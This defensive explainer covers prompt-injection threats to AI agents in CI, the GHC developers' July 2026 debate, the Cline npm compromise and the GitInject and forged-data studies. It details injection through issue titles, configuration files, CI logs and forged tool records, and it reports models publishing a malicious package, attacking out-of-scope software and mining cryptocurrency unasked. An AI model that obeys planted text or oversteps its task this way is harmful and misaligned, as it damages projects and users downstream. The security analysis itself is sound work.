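# AI agents in continuous integration: cryptomining on CI runners and malicious code in compilers

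## The threat and where it was raised

Continuous integration (CI) systems automatically build and test a software project each time its code changes. An AI agent is a language model that can act over several steps using tools, such as a shell or an account on an issue tracker. Some software projects now use agents alongside their CI systems to sort bug reports, review proposed changes or write fixes. On an open project, nearly anyone can file a bug report, so these agents read text written by strangers. They may also be able to start jobs on the project's machines or change its code. An attacker can plant instructions in a bug report to try to make an agent use that access to harm the project.

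The developers of the Glasgow Haskell Compiler (GHC) argued about this danger on their mailing list in July 2026. GHC is the compiler most Haskell programmers use to turn their source code into programs a computer can run. One developer said a hijacked agent might mine cryptocurrency on the project's build machines or slip malicious code into the compiler and related files.

### One bug report, from submission to merged fix

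Suppose a programmer finds that GHC uses all her laptop's memory whenever it compiles one particular file. She would ordinarily report this by opening an issue on GHC's GitLab. GitLab is software that hosts a project's code, its bug reports and the discussion of both. GHC runs its own copy, which a contributor describes as a sink of time and money in the ticket *Poor contribution experience*. She would also attach a reproducer, a small program that triggers the fault. Making it small is often most of the work, because her file belongs to a large company codebase and a GHC developer would much rather have twenty lines.

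A developer downloads the reproducer, compiles it, sees memory use climb and eventually finds the fault in the compiler. He submits a fix as a pull request (a merge request on GitLab), which is a proposed change that others review before it is merged. With the fix he includes a test case, a program that stays in the repository with its expected result so that CI will detect the fault if it returns. This program is usually a tidied version of the reproducer.

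The merge request starts CI, whose jobs run on a machine called a runner. A runner is hosted if the platform supplies the machine and self-hosted if the project does. The runner fetches the changed source, builds the compiler, runs the test cases and reports success or failure. A commit message in a batch of 50 that Peyton Jones (2025) pushed to GHC mentions that the project has separate "validate" and nightly jobs. The runner has to execute code that somebody has only proposed, because there is no other way to learn whether the code works.

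Once the jobs pass and a reviewer approves, the change is merged into the main branch and the issue closes. The commit message normally includes the bug number. For example, one commit that Gamari (2025) pushed corrects the conditions under which the compiler's source refers to a counter in Haskell's runtime system, and its message ends "Fixes #25576". After the merge, anyone who builds GHC from the main branch gets the change.

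A language model could do much of this work. An agent with a shell on a runner and an account on the tracker could read the new issue, shorten the reproducer by trial and error, and post the shorter version. To post it, the agent needs a token, a credential that lets a CI job or an agent act on the repository or another service.

Now suppose that the programmer is an attacker. Her bug report contains an instruction for any model that reads it to run a certain program on the runner, and the way the page displays the report hides this instruction from human readers. This is called prompt injection. An attacker plants instructions in text the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its operator had given them. She doesn't need to break into anything, because the agent runs the program with its own legitimate access.

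### The exchange of 27 July 2026

At 19:38 Central European time that Monday, Simon Jakobi, in *LLM-generated code review as a service*, offered other developers opt-in, machine-written reviews of their changes. Authors could request a review of their own merge requests, and maintainers could request one for any merge request. Jakobi would prompt a model, paid for from his own subscription, and post its output unedited, with a label giving the model, the effort setting and the exact prompt. The model would receive only the public change and public parts of the repository. He did not vouch for the output, which he compared to that of a linter, a program that flags suspicious code mechanically. He wrote that checking every finding himself would defeat the purpose. If the reviews proved useful, he added, the developers could look into automating them.

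The offer came at a sensitive time because GHC's policy on language models was still a draft. Simon Peyton Jones (2026) had circulated it six days earlier, hoping it was close to final.

Two hours later Zubin Duggal, who wrote from an address at the Haskell consultancy Well-Typed, said he was strongly opposed. He wanted a rule that would instead bar purely autonomous systems from posting on GHC's GitLab without advance clearance from the administrators or contributors. People could still have a model isolate a reproducer or draft a patch and then post the result themselves. One of his reasons was that developers build a common understanding of the code through review, whereas whatever understanding a model forms is lost when its session ends. He also feared that bots would answer bots on the tracker until the discussion had no connection with the original problem.

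Duggal's third reason was prompt injection. GitLab comments are untrusted input, he wrote, and language models "fundamentally cannot discriminate between instructions and data". Hidden text in a comment, a reproducer or a linked page might get a model to spam the tracker or to edit and delete people's earlier comments. It might also lead to "mining bitcoin on the CI runners", or to attempts to put malicious code into "the compiler, testcases, reproducers". He presented these attacks as possibilities ("You can imagine"), and nobody in the discussion reported an actual one. He was open to two narrowly defined bots, if the community audited and approved them first.

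At 22:18 Cheng Shao, another developer, pointed out that Jakobi was offering to use his own account to paste text where an author had asked for it, not to install a bot triggered by a label on a merge request. Half an hour later Andreas Klebinger understood the offer the same way, and Jakobi confirmed that this was what he meant.

Jakobi told Duggal that he did not quite see what prompt injection had to do with his offer. He said that he might need some safeguards, but that the model would run on his own system, accounts on GHC's GitLab already needed verification, and recent models were increasingly resistant to injection.

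The first of these replies is the strongest, and the next part of this section returns to it. Verification does help against the kind of abuse GHC has had. Gamari (2023), in *Haskell GitLab abuse*, reported removing a pocket of spam made up of many projects created by a few users. But verification at best checks the person who opens an account, and a verified person can still write a malicious bug report, or paste in text from elsewhere without knowing what it contains.

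At 22:40, Duggal advised against letting any model post, push commits or trigger pipelines on GitLab without a human in the loop, and said that the claim of increasing resistance did not match his experience. His argument concerned the harness, the software that wraps a model, passes it the results of its tools and adds reminders. The harness marks these reminders with tags similar to those in a web page. Tool output can contain the same tags, and nothing removes or checks them, so a fake reminder looks exactly like a real one to the model. Duggal said that he had a few working demonstrations, none of them very clever, which he could show privately. Jakobi wanted to run them against Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model with a reputation for resisting such tricks. Neither man posted a result to the list.

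The two claims can both be true. Duggal said that the channel gives the model no reliable marker to distinguish its operator's words from a stranger's. Jakobi said that even without such a marker, a model can learn to distrust suspicious text and refuse most of it. Neither gave figures for how often a model refuses, which would need to be measured. Maintainers who rely on these refusals are still at risk, because the model may not refuse every time and an attacker whose first bug report fails can file another.

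### How much of the objection applies to a pasted review

Shao's correction resolves most of these concerns, because a model that only passes text to Jakobi cannot start a CI job and so cannot mine cryptocurrency on GHC's runners. It also cannot push commits or delete anyone's comments. Jakobi immediately agreed with Duggal's advice about write access and said that his service needed no such access.

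The argument from "my own system" depends on how the reviewing model is run. A developer's computer usually holds the credentials he uses to push code. A model used through a plain text box cannot access them, but if the model is an agent with a shell on that computer, a planted instruction might reach the project through Jakobi's own account. His system would then be less separate from GHC's than it seemed.

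Even with a plain text box, a planted instruction could affect the review. The change that Jakobi gives the model may come from an outsider, who could hide a comment in it instructing the model to ignore a flaw or recommend something harmful. Jakobi had promised to post reviews verbatim and had said that he would not check them, so he would not filter out bad advice. A maintainer who trusted the review might then approve bad code. This is a much less direct way to tamper with a compiler, and it fails if the maintainer reads the code properly.

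Other people's agents are a further complication, because an agent that reads a merge request also reads the comments below it, including any machine-written review. Jakobi seems to have anticipated this. When he later proposed storing the reviews in a separate repository, he remarked that developers who worried about their agents reading the reviews could block access to it.

Shao's correction doesn't affect Duggal's other two reasons, since pages of generated text change a discussion in the same way no matter who pastes them in. Duggal's warning about injection applies better to the automated service that Jakobi had mentioned as a possible follow-up than to the service on offer, because someone has to give an automated reviewer at least an account and a token.

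### What became of the offer

Most of the messages that followed were about noise. Andreas Klebinger (2026) had used Opus 5 that same day to audit some GHC code for one specific kind of bug, and it reported seven items. One could occur only if conditions enforced by another check were violated. The model itself had marked another as safe because of a basic rule of GHC's register allocator. Four were correct but pointless, and one was a real bug that he already knew about. He needed perhaps five minutes to check the false reports, but he knows that part of the compiler, and he thought someone else could easily lose an hour or much longer. Shao added that a finished diagnosis, even one hidden until clicked, draws a reviewer's attention towards what the model found and away from what it missed.

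Sebastian Graf and Simon Peyton Jones were more receptive. Graf observed that linters and compiler warnings are noisy too, and that they halt GHC's validate pipelines, whereas nobody has to request a review. Peyton Jones (2026) was willing to try the service because he thought catching even one bug before it does damage is worth a lot. He suggested a three-line comment with a link to the full text. He also agreed that models should not act autonomously on GHC's GitLab, and noted that Jakobi was not proposing this.

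Duggal, Jakobi and Peyton Jones disagreed most loudly, but they wanted nearly the same thing on security. All three opposed letting a model act unsupervised on the project's GitLab. They disagreed about whether machine-written text belongs in a conversation between people.

Jakobi partly accepted this objection. On 30 July he proposed to publish his reviews as snippets, which are separate pages on GitLab, with only a visible link from the merge request. Jakobi (2026) also announced a tool, GlaHiCo, in which a "finder" agent looks for faults and a "verifier" agent checks each finding separately. He modelled it on Sashiko, a review system for the Linux kernel with a claimed false-positive rate of around 20%. In a follow-up message, Jakobi (2026) said GlaHiCo was ready for trial runs on request, but warned that for now it was made for a "high-trust" environment. He added that anyone who wanted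 to experiment with prompt injection should do so on their own machine and at their own risk. The warning is sensible, and it also supports part of Duggal's argument, since a tool that needs it depends on the good behaviour of the people whose code it reads.

Moritz Angermann remained unpersuaded about the text itself. He continued to argue that developers should keep unedited model output out of the human discussion altogether, in private email for instance. *A shared statement on our environment in the face of LLMs* (2026), which he and Julian Ospald had published on 28 July, emphasized human collaboration. In their later correspondence, Jakobi (2026) reported that his private trials had caught bugs that both the test suite and human reviewers had missed. Jakobi suggested starting with private reviews of drafts, running the service publicly only after the human review was over, and conducting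 a small survey "in three months or so", around the end of October 2026, on how the service was affecting the project.

### The two harms

Spam and deleted comments are a nuisance that an administrator can usually fix. Duggal's other two examples are more serious, and they differ in what the attacker takes and how long the damage lasts.

Cryptomining means using computation to earn cryptocurrency, in this case on someone else's machine without permission. A runner suits this purpose because it offers a lot of processor time and works unattended. The project, or whoever lends it the machines, pays for the electricity or the rented hours, and its developers wait longer for their own jobs. When an administrator stops the job, the mining stops and the compiler is unchanged, provided that the job left nothing else running and the intruder did nothing but mine. The second condition may not hold,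 since access that allows mining often allows other things.

Tampering steals trust. Each of the three places that Duggal named exposes different people:

- Malicious code in the compiler can reach everyone who installs it. It can go further still, because a compiler produces the machine code of every program that passes through it, and so it can corrupt a program whose own source is clean. The people who run that program may never have heard of Haskell.
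- A malicious test case runs in CI and on the computers of developers who run the test suite for themselves. A test with a doctored expected result does its harm more quietly, by letting a fault through.
- A malicious reproducer reaches the developer who downloads it in order to see the bug. Haskell lets a source file execute code while GHC compiles it, so compiling the file can be enough.

Stopping a job does not remove malicious code from the repository, from any release the project has built from it, or from the disks of people who have installed that release. Someone has to find the code before anyone can remove it, and whoever put it there will have tried to make it look like ordinary work. A project can also limit its losses from mining by capping how long a job may run and how many run at once, but no such setting limits the damage from a compromised compiler. A maintainer could therefore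 reasonably accept a small risk of mining from a useful agent and still refuse it any means of changing what the project ships.

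## Tracing what outsiders can write to what the agent can do

A maintainer who could tolerate some mining but not tampering needs to know which of the two an attacker could make a particular agent do. A threat model is a better guide to this than the agent's job, because a bot that only sorts bug reports may have a shell on a runner, which a bot that writes patches may lack. The model consists of three lists (what strangers can write, what the agent can use, and what it can reach) and the paths that connect them.

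### Drawing up the lists

The first step is to list the inputs that outsiders can write. These include bug reports and comments, as well as short fields that are easy to forget, such as issue titles, branch names and commit messages. They also include reproducers, web pages linked from a bug report if the agent can fetch them, and CI logs, because a stranger's test program can print anything into a log. It is best to check the raw text rather than the page a browser displays. In June 2026 Microsoft described injection attempts in public repositories that used agents from several vendors, and one attempt was in a type of comment that browsers hide but models receive.

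The trace also needs to record who can change each input, and until when. In *Copilot or Coconspirator*, the security researcher Adnan Khan described a flaw in GitHub's Copilot agent, which starts work on an issue once a maintainer assigns it. A stranger could file a harmless request, wait for the assignment, and change the text in the seconds before the agent read it. The agent would then act on text the maintainer had not approved, and the stranger could restore the original afterwards. GitHub fixed the flaw in July 2025, but a project that builds its own agent can easily introduce it again.

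The list should next cover the agent's tools and tokens. Each tool's entry should record what the tool can reach, which is often more than its purpose suggests. For example, Anthropic supplies software that runs its Claude model inside a GitHub CI job. Anthropic had isolated the shell and removed credentials from its environment, but Microsoft found that the file-reading tool ran outside this isolation and could read the job's API key, through which use of the model is billed. Anthropic blocked that route in May 2026. A maintainer would have missed this problem by listing the tool as "reads source files" instead of "reads any file the job can read." Similarly, if the prompt tells an agent to use its token only for comments, but the token also permits pushing code, the list should include pushing code.

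The last list covers assets. A runner may hold the repository's contents, a token for the repository, cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages and keys to other companies' services. A compiler project should also list processor time and anything one job leaves behind for another, including the disk of a self-hosted runner that isn't wiped between jobs and the build cache, which stores results for later jobs to reuse. Things left behind are the easiest to overlook because the harm happens in a job unrelated to the agent.

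Once the lists are complete, the maintainer takes one input at a time and asks which tool could act on it, what that tool could change, and who or what uses the changed thing next. She follows the path until it reaches one of the two harms or is blocked, for example by a missing permission. The exercise assumes that the model obeys the planted text, so she can't count the model's judgment as a block. Researchers have measured how often models obey such text, but this affects only how likely a path is.

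### The confused deputy

Checking only what strangers themselves may do is not enough. On most projects they can't push to the repository or use its secrets, but a malicious bug report can still do harm if the agent that reads it has those permissions. This problem is older than language models, and the standard example of it involves a compiler.

In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy told a story he called nearly true about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler kept statistics on language use, so the administrators had allowed it to write files in its own directory. Users could also name a file for debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. He had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

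A confused deputy is a trusted party that someone else induces to use its authority on their behalf. Hardy's compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, but it could not specify which authority to use for a given file. Hardy also pointed out that the code for debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong only when somebody gave the compiler its licence. Similarly, an agent that has worked safely for months can become unsafe when a maintainer gives it one more permission.

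An agent on an issue tracker is in the compiler's position because it holds the project's token while handling a stranger's request. The compiler confused two authorities but never treated a file name as part of its own program, whereas a language model can mistake the stranger's text for instructions, as Duggal warned. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", attributes this mistake to the operator's instructions and the stranger's text being joined in a single sequence.

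Tymshare's first remedy was to let the compiler declare which authority it was using. That would do little for an agent, since planted text could also persuade it to declare the wrong one. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are objects that both identify a file and permit a program to write to it. A user can pass on only the permissions he has. The nearest equivalent for an agent would be a token that lets it comment on the issue that triggered it and do nothing else.

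### Three candidate agents for one project

Consider an invented compiler project called Alder. Anyone may open an issue or propose a change. Ordinary CI jobs test the proposals, and a nightly job builds the compiler and publishes it with a release token. All of these jobs share a build cache to save time. Alder's maintainers are thinking about three agents, and their threat model looks like this:

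| Agent | Strangers' text it reads | Tools and tokens | Assets within reach | Mining on Alder's runners? | Tampering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer whose output a person pastes in | The proposed change, its comments and its description | None: a plain text box | The judgement of whoever reads the review | No | Only if a bad review persuades a maintainer to merge bad code |
| Agent that comments by itself | Issues, comments, proposed changes, reproducers as text | A file reader and a token for posting comments; no shell | The discussion, and other people's agents that read it | No | Only through bad advice to a maintainer or another agent |
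| Agent that pushes commits and starts pipelines | All of the above, and CI logs | A shell on a runner; a token for pushing branches and starting jobs | Processor time, source, test cases, stored reproducers, the build cache and, through the cache, the nightly release | Yes | Yes |

The reviewer resembles the service that Jakobi offered to GHC's developers, and here too a careful reading of the code blocks the one path to harm. The row would change if the person pasting the code gave the model a shell on his own laptop, because an attacker could then mine cryptocurrency there at his expense and try to steal his credentials.

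For the agent that comments by itself, both answers hold only if a comment is just text. GitLab treats certain lines in a comment as commands, and one of them merges the request if the account that posts it has the right to merge. Alder's maintainers would have to check that the bot's account lacks such rights and whether its file reader can reach its own token, as Anthropic's could reach the API key.

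The agent that pushes commits has several paths to each harm. It could start a miner from its shell, or push a commit whose CI job mines after the agent has finished. It could also write malicious code into the compiler, a test case or a stored reproducer. Alder still requires a human to approve every merge, which blocks the path through the source code if the reviewer spots the problem. But approval doesn't prevent mining or protect the build cache, because the pipeline runs before anyone reviews the change.

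An agent that pushes a stranger's code to a branch can also give that code more privileges than the stranger could. Khan explained that on GitHub, a CI job for a proposal from an outsider's own copy of the repository can't use the project's secrets and has a read-only token. A job for a branch inside the repository may have secrets and a token that can write. Copilot pushed its work to such branches, and GitHub relied on maintainers to approve any job Copilot started. Until a fix in May 2025, however, an outsider could start a job on Copilot's branch without that approval. Khan expects developers who tire of approving these jobs to automate the approval, which would leave only the check on the wording of the original request.

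An agent whose tools can't mine cryptocurrency may still let an outsider propose malicious code. Microsoft found a bot that answered new issues on a copy of a large documentation project. It could search the files, read them and open pull requests, and as far as Microsoft describes, it had no shell. Someone filed a request for "diagnostic telemetry" that led the bot, step by step, to add hidden code to a documentation page and propose the change under its own name. Had a maintainer merged it, the page would have run the attacker's code in visitors' browsers. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to test his methods.

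### The lethal trifecta and what it leaves out

Many developers judge an agent by a shorter test, Willison's "lethal trifecta", which says an agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. If any of the three is missing, the theft fails. One of his examples is a connector that let a model use a GitHub account. The connector could read a public issue written by an attacker, open the user's private repositories and publish their contents in a pull request.

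Willison offers this as a test for data theft, and it works well for that, but using it as a general test of safety would be a mistake for a compiler project. An open-source compiler has little private data because its code and most of its discussions are public. An agent on a runner with no credentials could therefore pass the test easily and still be used for mining or tampering. Mining needs only untrusted input, the ability to run code, and computing time. The miner must connect to the outside for the attacker to be paid, but it doesn't have to send anything secret. Tampering needs untrusted input and a way to change something the project ships. It needs no private data, and no message has to leave the project until the next release.

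Microsoft recommends a broader version called the Agents Rule of Two. An agent should never have all three of these properties: it processes untrusted input, it can access sensitive systems or secrets, and it can change things or communicate externally. The rule covers much more than theft, because running a shell command or opening a pull request counts as changing things. But an agent that reads strangers' issues and has a shell on a runner without secrets has only two of the three properties, and it can still mine cryptocurrency. The rule works for Alder only if the maintainers count the runner's processor time and the shared cache as sensitive systems, which they might not think to do.

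### How an agent comes to do harm

The dangers described so far come from planted instructions. Harm can also come through an agent or its account when someone steals a credential or alters the agent's software, or when the model takes a harmful step that nobody asked for. A defence against one of these causes may be useless against the others.

An attacker who steals the agent's token can use it from their own computer, where the agent's prompt, its tool list and the model's caution don't restrain them. Only the token's permissions and lifetime limit what they can do with it. This is another reason to list each token's full permissions in the threat model.

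An attacker who compromises the agent's software, or a package that runs beside it, can give the agent orders directly. In August 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a widely used build tool, started the coding agents they found on developers' computers, turned off their permission checks and used them to look for data to steal, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026). SC Media reported on two waves of self-spreading malware in May and June 2026 that exploited, among other things, files that configure AI coding assistants. The first wave compromised more than 170 packages.

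The list of inputs should include files, such as AGENTS.md, that the agent's software loads as trusted project guidance. Prompt injection through such a file is called configuration-file injection. An outsider can propose a change to it as to any other file. If the agent loads the file from the proposed version of the code instead of the main branch, the outsider has written part of the agent's instructions before any maintainer has looked at them.

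Harmful action that nobody asked for is the least familiar of these, and most of the evidence comes from tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a Claude model that was told it was in a simulation without internet access. It published a malicious package on the public Python registry PyPI, and 15 real systems ran it. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, attacked software outside the scope of its task in some simulated runs (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). An experimental agent called ROME also reportedly mined cryptocurrency without being asked during its training.

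Both evaluations gave the models hacking tasks, so they provide little evidence of how often an agent would attack a software supply chain while sorting bug reports. They do show that an agent can carry out such an attack without instructions from an outsider. If Alder closed its tracker to outsiders, it would remove most planted instructions but not the other dangers. Taking away the agent's shell or its right to push would help against both planted instructions and unrequested actions, and a narrower token would also limit what a thief could do with it.

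### Cline: from an issue title to an npm release

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool available as a code editor extension and a command-line program. On 21 December 2025, its developers added a CI job that had Claude examine every new GitHub issue. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the job by opening an issue, the issue's title went into the prompt, and Claude could run shell commands. In *Post-mortem*, the company's account of what went wrong, Saoud Rizwan (2026) concluded that this was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

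As a precaution, the developers had given the job only read access to the repository and none of the tokens that Cline used to publish releases, though it could write to issues. The only secret directly exposed was the Claude API key. In Alder's terms, this was the agent that comments by itself, but it also had access to a shell.

An attacker could reach the release through the build cache. Any job that runs on the main branch of a GitHub repository can read and write a common cache, even if nobody set up caching for that job. Cline's nightly release job took third-party packages from this cache, and Willison (2026) noted that the issue job and the nightly job used the same name for the stored packages. A job can't overwrite an existing entry, but since November 2025 GitHub has deleted the least recently used entries as soon as a cache exceeds 10 GB, instead of once a day. An attacker who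 controlled the issue job could therefore overfill the cache, wait for GitHub to delete the genuine entries and store doctored ones under the same names. The nightly job, which had the publishing tokens, would then load the doctored packages and run the attacker's code.

Those tokens could also publish regular releases. The two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tie tokens to a publisher rather than to a single extension. On npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, Cline used one package for both its nightly and its regular releases. So a token from the nightly job was enough to send an update to every user.

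In *Clinejection*, Khan demonstrated the start of this chain. He made a copy of Cline's repository, used his own API key, and planted instructions in an issue title. Claude ran his code in every attempt, though he didn't say how many he made. He inferred the remaining steps from Cline's public configuration and his earlier research on GitHub's cache. He reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and followed up several times without getting it fixed. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the job within half an hour.

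Someone else may already have broken in by then. Khan noticed that Cline's nightly job had failed several times between 31 January and 3 February, and that the failures showed signs of a cache-poisoning tool he had released as a demonstration. He thought someone had poisoned the cache, but he couldn't tell whether they had got in through the issue job, or whether they were an attacker or another researcher. On 10 February an anonymous correspondent told him they had working credentials for publishing Cline.

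Cline was replacing its credentials at the time but deleted the wrong npm token, so the exposed one still worked. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, an unknown party used it to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. Rizwan reported that the program itself was byte-for-byte identical to the previous release. The only addition was an instruction to also install OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. The version was available for about eight hours.

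Rizwan called the addition benign and said it posed no security risk. Snyk, which sells security tools and has a partnership with Cline, was more wary because OpenClaw can run commands and read files. Whoever published the package could as easily have made it install something much worse.

It is not certain that the attacker got the token by prompt injection. Rizwan described how an attacker could do so through the issue title and the cache, but did not explain how the third party obtained the token used on 17 February. Khan wrote that the publisher was "presumably" someone who had exploited the same flaw. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* qualifies the claim with "reportedly", while Snyk stated it as fact. The failures in the nightly job make this route the most likely, but neither Khan nor Rizwan identified an issue containing the attacker's instructions.

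For a threat model, the existence of an open path matters more than who used it. Cline had denied the agent permission to push code, which blocked the obvious path, and Rizwan's audit found no unauthorized commits in the source repository. A reviewer who read every source change would have missed the unauthorized line because it was only in the published package. If Alder gave its commenting agent a shell and kept its shared cache, the table would need a "Yes" under both mining and tampering, even if the agent's token still allowed it only to post comments.

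## How often agents in CI follow planted instructions

Recent models usually don't obey a stranger's text, although the threat model assumes that they do. In published tests, the newest models refuse nearly all the plain instructions that strangers write into bug reports and descriptions of changes, which supports Jakobi's claim against Duggal on this point. Many models refuse much less often when the text arrives in a configuration file or imitates the output of the agent's own tools. No published rate of obedience is low enough for a project to rely on refusals alone when it gives an agent a shell or the right to push.

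### Live attacks on throwaway repositories

Most tests of prompt injection simulate the agent's tools. When the model issues a command, the test program returns a prepared answer without running it. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) uses real CI jobs instead. Its software creates a new public GitHub repository, installs a job in which an AI agent reviews pull requests or answers issues, and submits an attack as an outsider would. After the job finishes, the software checks what happened and deletes the repository.

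The researchers tried eleven kinds of attack on five such jobs, which ran agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. They used the vendors' published configurations, except that for Google's agent they chose a trigger that gives the job access to the project's secrets even when an outsider proposes the change. Google documents this option with a security warning. The attacker could only open issues, comment and propose changes. The jobs started without a maintainer's approval. Where approval is required, a maintainer can stop all of these attacks by withholding it.

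The researchers tried 23 combinations of attack and job, since not every attack applies to every job. Fifteen succeeded against at least one model, and at least one serious attack succeeded against each of the four providers' agents. The researchers ran every attack five times on each model they tested it with, and on GitHub the five runs always had the same result. For most attacks, they could tell from the repository whether the attack had succeeded, for example when a token appeared in a public comment. When an attack targeted the agent's judgement, a second model graded the review and the researchers checked each verdict by hand.

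### Pull-request text and configuration files

Two of the attacker's goals allow a direct comparison between planting the instruction in a pull request's description and planting it in a configuration file (CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md) that the pull request adds. One goal is to make the agent publish the job's token in its review, and the other is to make it approve a change that contains a security flaw. The table shows how many attacks worked on each model. The middle column also includes attacks through the text of issues.

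| Model | Worked through pull-request or issue text | Worked through a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

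Six of the nine models refused every instruction planted in ordinary text, but seven carried out both attacks when the instructions were in a configuration file, for a total of fourteen successful attacks. When the researchers moved the same instructions to the pull request's description, ten of those fourteen attacks failed.

The difference comes from how the agent's software assembles the prompt. The software presents a pull request's description as material to work on, and developers have trained their models to be wary of instructions in such material. It presents a configuration file as guidance from the project; Anthropic's software, for instance, instructs the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md. The tested jobs loaded such files from the proposed version of the code, with no indication to the model that an outsider had written them. Vendors cannot simply stop trusting these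 files, because agents still need a way to receive a project's real conventions.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 nevertheless did not follow the planted instructions in either file. Presumably the instructions themselves looked suspicious, but Isbarov and colleagues did not isolate the cause, and two attacks per model are too few to show a trend. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Google model they tested, followed the instructions in both files. A maintainer therefore can't assume that a newer model will ignore instructions planted this way.

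The attack on the agent's judgement is the more worrying of the two for a compiler project because it needs neither a shell nor a credential. The pull request added a web-security module that compared secret tokens in a flawed way. The accompanying CLAUDE.md said that a separate team reviewed such comparisons and that the agent should not comment on them. Claude had reported the flaw when the file was absent, but with the file present it raised only other issues.

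Isbarov and colleagues also repeated both attacks on GitLab, the platform GHC uses, with Anthropic's Claude Code as the agent. Each attack succeeded in all five runs through the configuration file and failed in all five through the merge request's description. The result should concern any GitLab project that lets an agent review strangers' changes, although the researchers wrote the GitLab job themselves and tested neither GitLab's own assistant, Duo, nor self-hosted runners. On a third platform, Hugging Face, stealing the token worked in all five runs even through the description. The researchers suspect, but did not confirm, that their agent there did not separate the two kinds of text.

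### How much five runs can show

A model that resists an attack in all five test runs may still follow the planted instructions fairly often. Isbarov and colleagues calculate 95% confidence intervals with Wilson's method, which is standard for small samples. When no attack succeeds in *n* runs, the upper end of the interval is 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84). For five runs that is 43.4%, so the results with no successful attacks on Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 are compatible with an attack that works two times in five. A tester would need about 380 runs without a successful attack to bring the upper end down to 1%.

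Those runs would still test only one attack. To check whether their results depended on exact wording, the researchers had another model write ten paraphrases of each text and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the paraphrases in configuration files worked, and all those in pull-request descriptions failed. But paraphrases keep the original idea, and a different idea may succeed where that one failed. A. Guan's *Comment and Control*, a disclosure of April 2026, described thefts of credentials from Anthropic's, Google's and GitHub's agents through pull-request titles, issue text and hidden comments. In the table, the Claude models never followed instructions planted through that channel.

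Simulators make it easy to run many tests, but they can miss attacks that work on real CI runners. Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulators, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, with live results for the same 69 combinations of attack, model and task. Fourteen of these had succeeded on GitHub. AgentDojo predicted failure for ten of the fourteen (71%), and the other two predicted failure for all of them. In a typical miss, the model followed the planted instructions and looked for a credential where GitHub's checkout step stores it, but the simulated machine had nothing there, so the simulator recorded a failed attack. AgentDojo also wrongly predicted success eight times, for attacks that real network rules or isolation would have blocked. None of the three was built to imitate a CI runner, so a good score on them isn't evidence that an agent is safe on one.

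### The nearest tests to mining and tampering

None of the eleven scenarios or the further experiments in the appendices involves cryptomining or a compiler, but three tests are similar enough to be useful.

The attack most similar to cryptomining runs up the project's bill. The attacker fills a pull request's description to GitHub's length limit and gets the agent to write a long reply. This worked in all five runs on every model the researchers tried it with, including Opus 4.7. With Opus 4.7, each such pull request cost the owner about $1.11, and even a refusal cost $0.32, because the model has to read the text before it can refuse. As with mining, the project pays for computation it did not want, but here the attacker earns nothing. The attack's success is also little evidence of whether the same model would start a miner, since the attacker only asks the agent to carry on with its job.

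The published scenario closest to tampering is one in which a stranger manipulates a reviewing agent into approving flawed code. This removes one check, though a human reviewer may still catch the flaw.

The appendices describe a more direct attack, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested when the researchers asked for ideas. A proposed test fails and prints planted instructions into the CI log. A second job gives the log to an agent to repair the fault, and the agent follows the instructions and moves a release tag, the label by which users fetch a particular version, to unreviewed code. The agent moved the tag in all five attempts from the repository owner's account. The second job never started when the attack came from an outsider's account, because for changes from someone else's copy of the repository, GitHub leaves blank a piece of information that the job needs. A project that builds a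 similar repair agent on another platform, or that first copies outsiders' changes to its own branches, might not have this protection.

### Forged data

An attacker can mislead an agent without giving it an instruction. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, planted text that imitates the records an agent's software keeps, such as who wrote a comment or what a command returned. The agent continues with its user's task but relies on false information. The fake harness reminders that Duggal warned about are closely related.

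Choi and colleagues demonstrated an attack that worked against Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. A developer asks the agent to review a pull request and merge it if the code is sound. The pull request's description contains text forged to look like the agent's own record of fetching the code, with harmless code in place of the real change. The agent reads the description first, reviews and approves the invented code, and merges the real change without looking at it. All three agents ask the user for confirmation before they run a command, but the reasoning they displayed relied on the forged record, so the merge looked safe. A developer who trusted the agent's account would have confirmed the merge, although opening the change would have revealed the malicious code.

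In a second demonstration, the developer tells the agent to apply only a fix that a maintainer has recommended, and a stranger forges a comment that appears to contain one. After the same kind of uninformative confirmation, the agent runs the stranger's command on the developer's computer, and that command could be one that starts a cryptominer.

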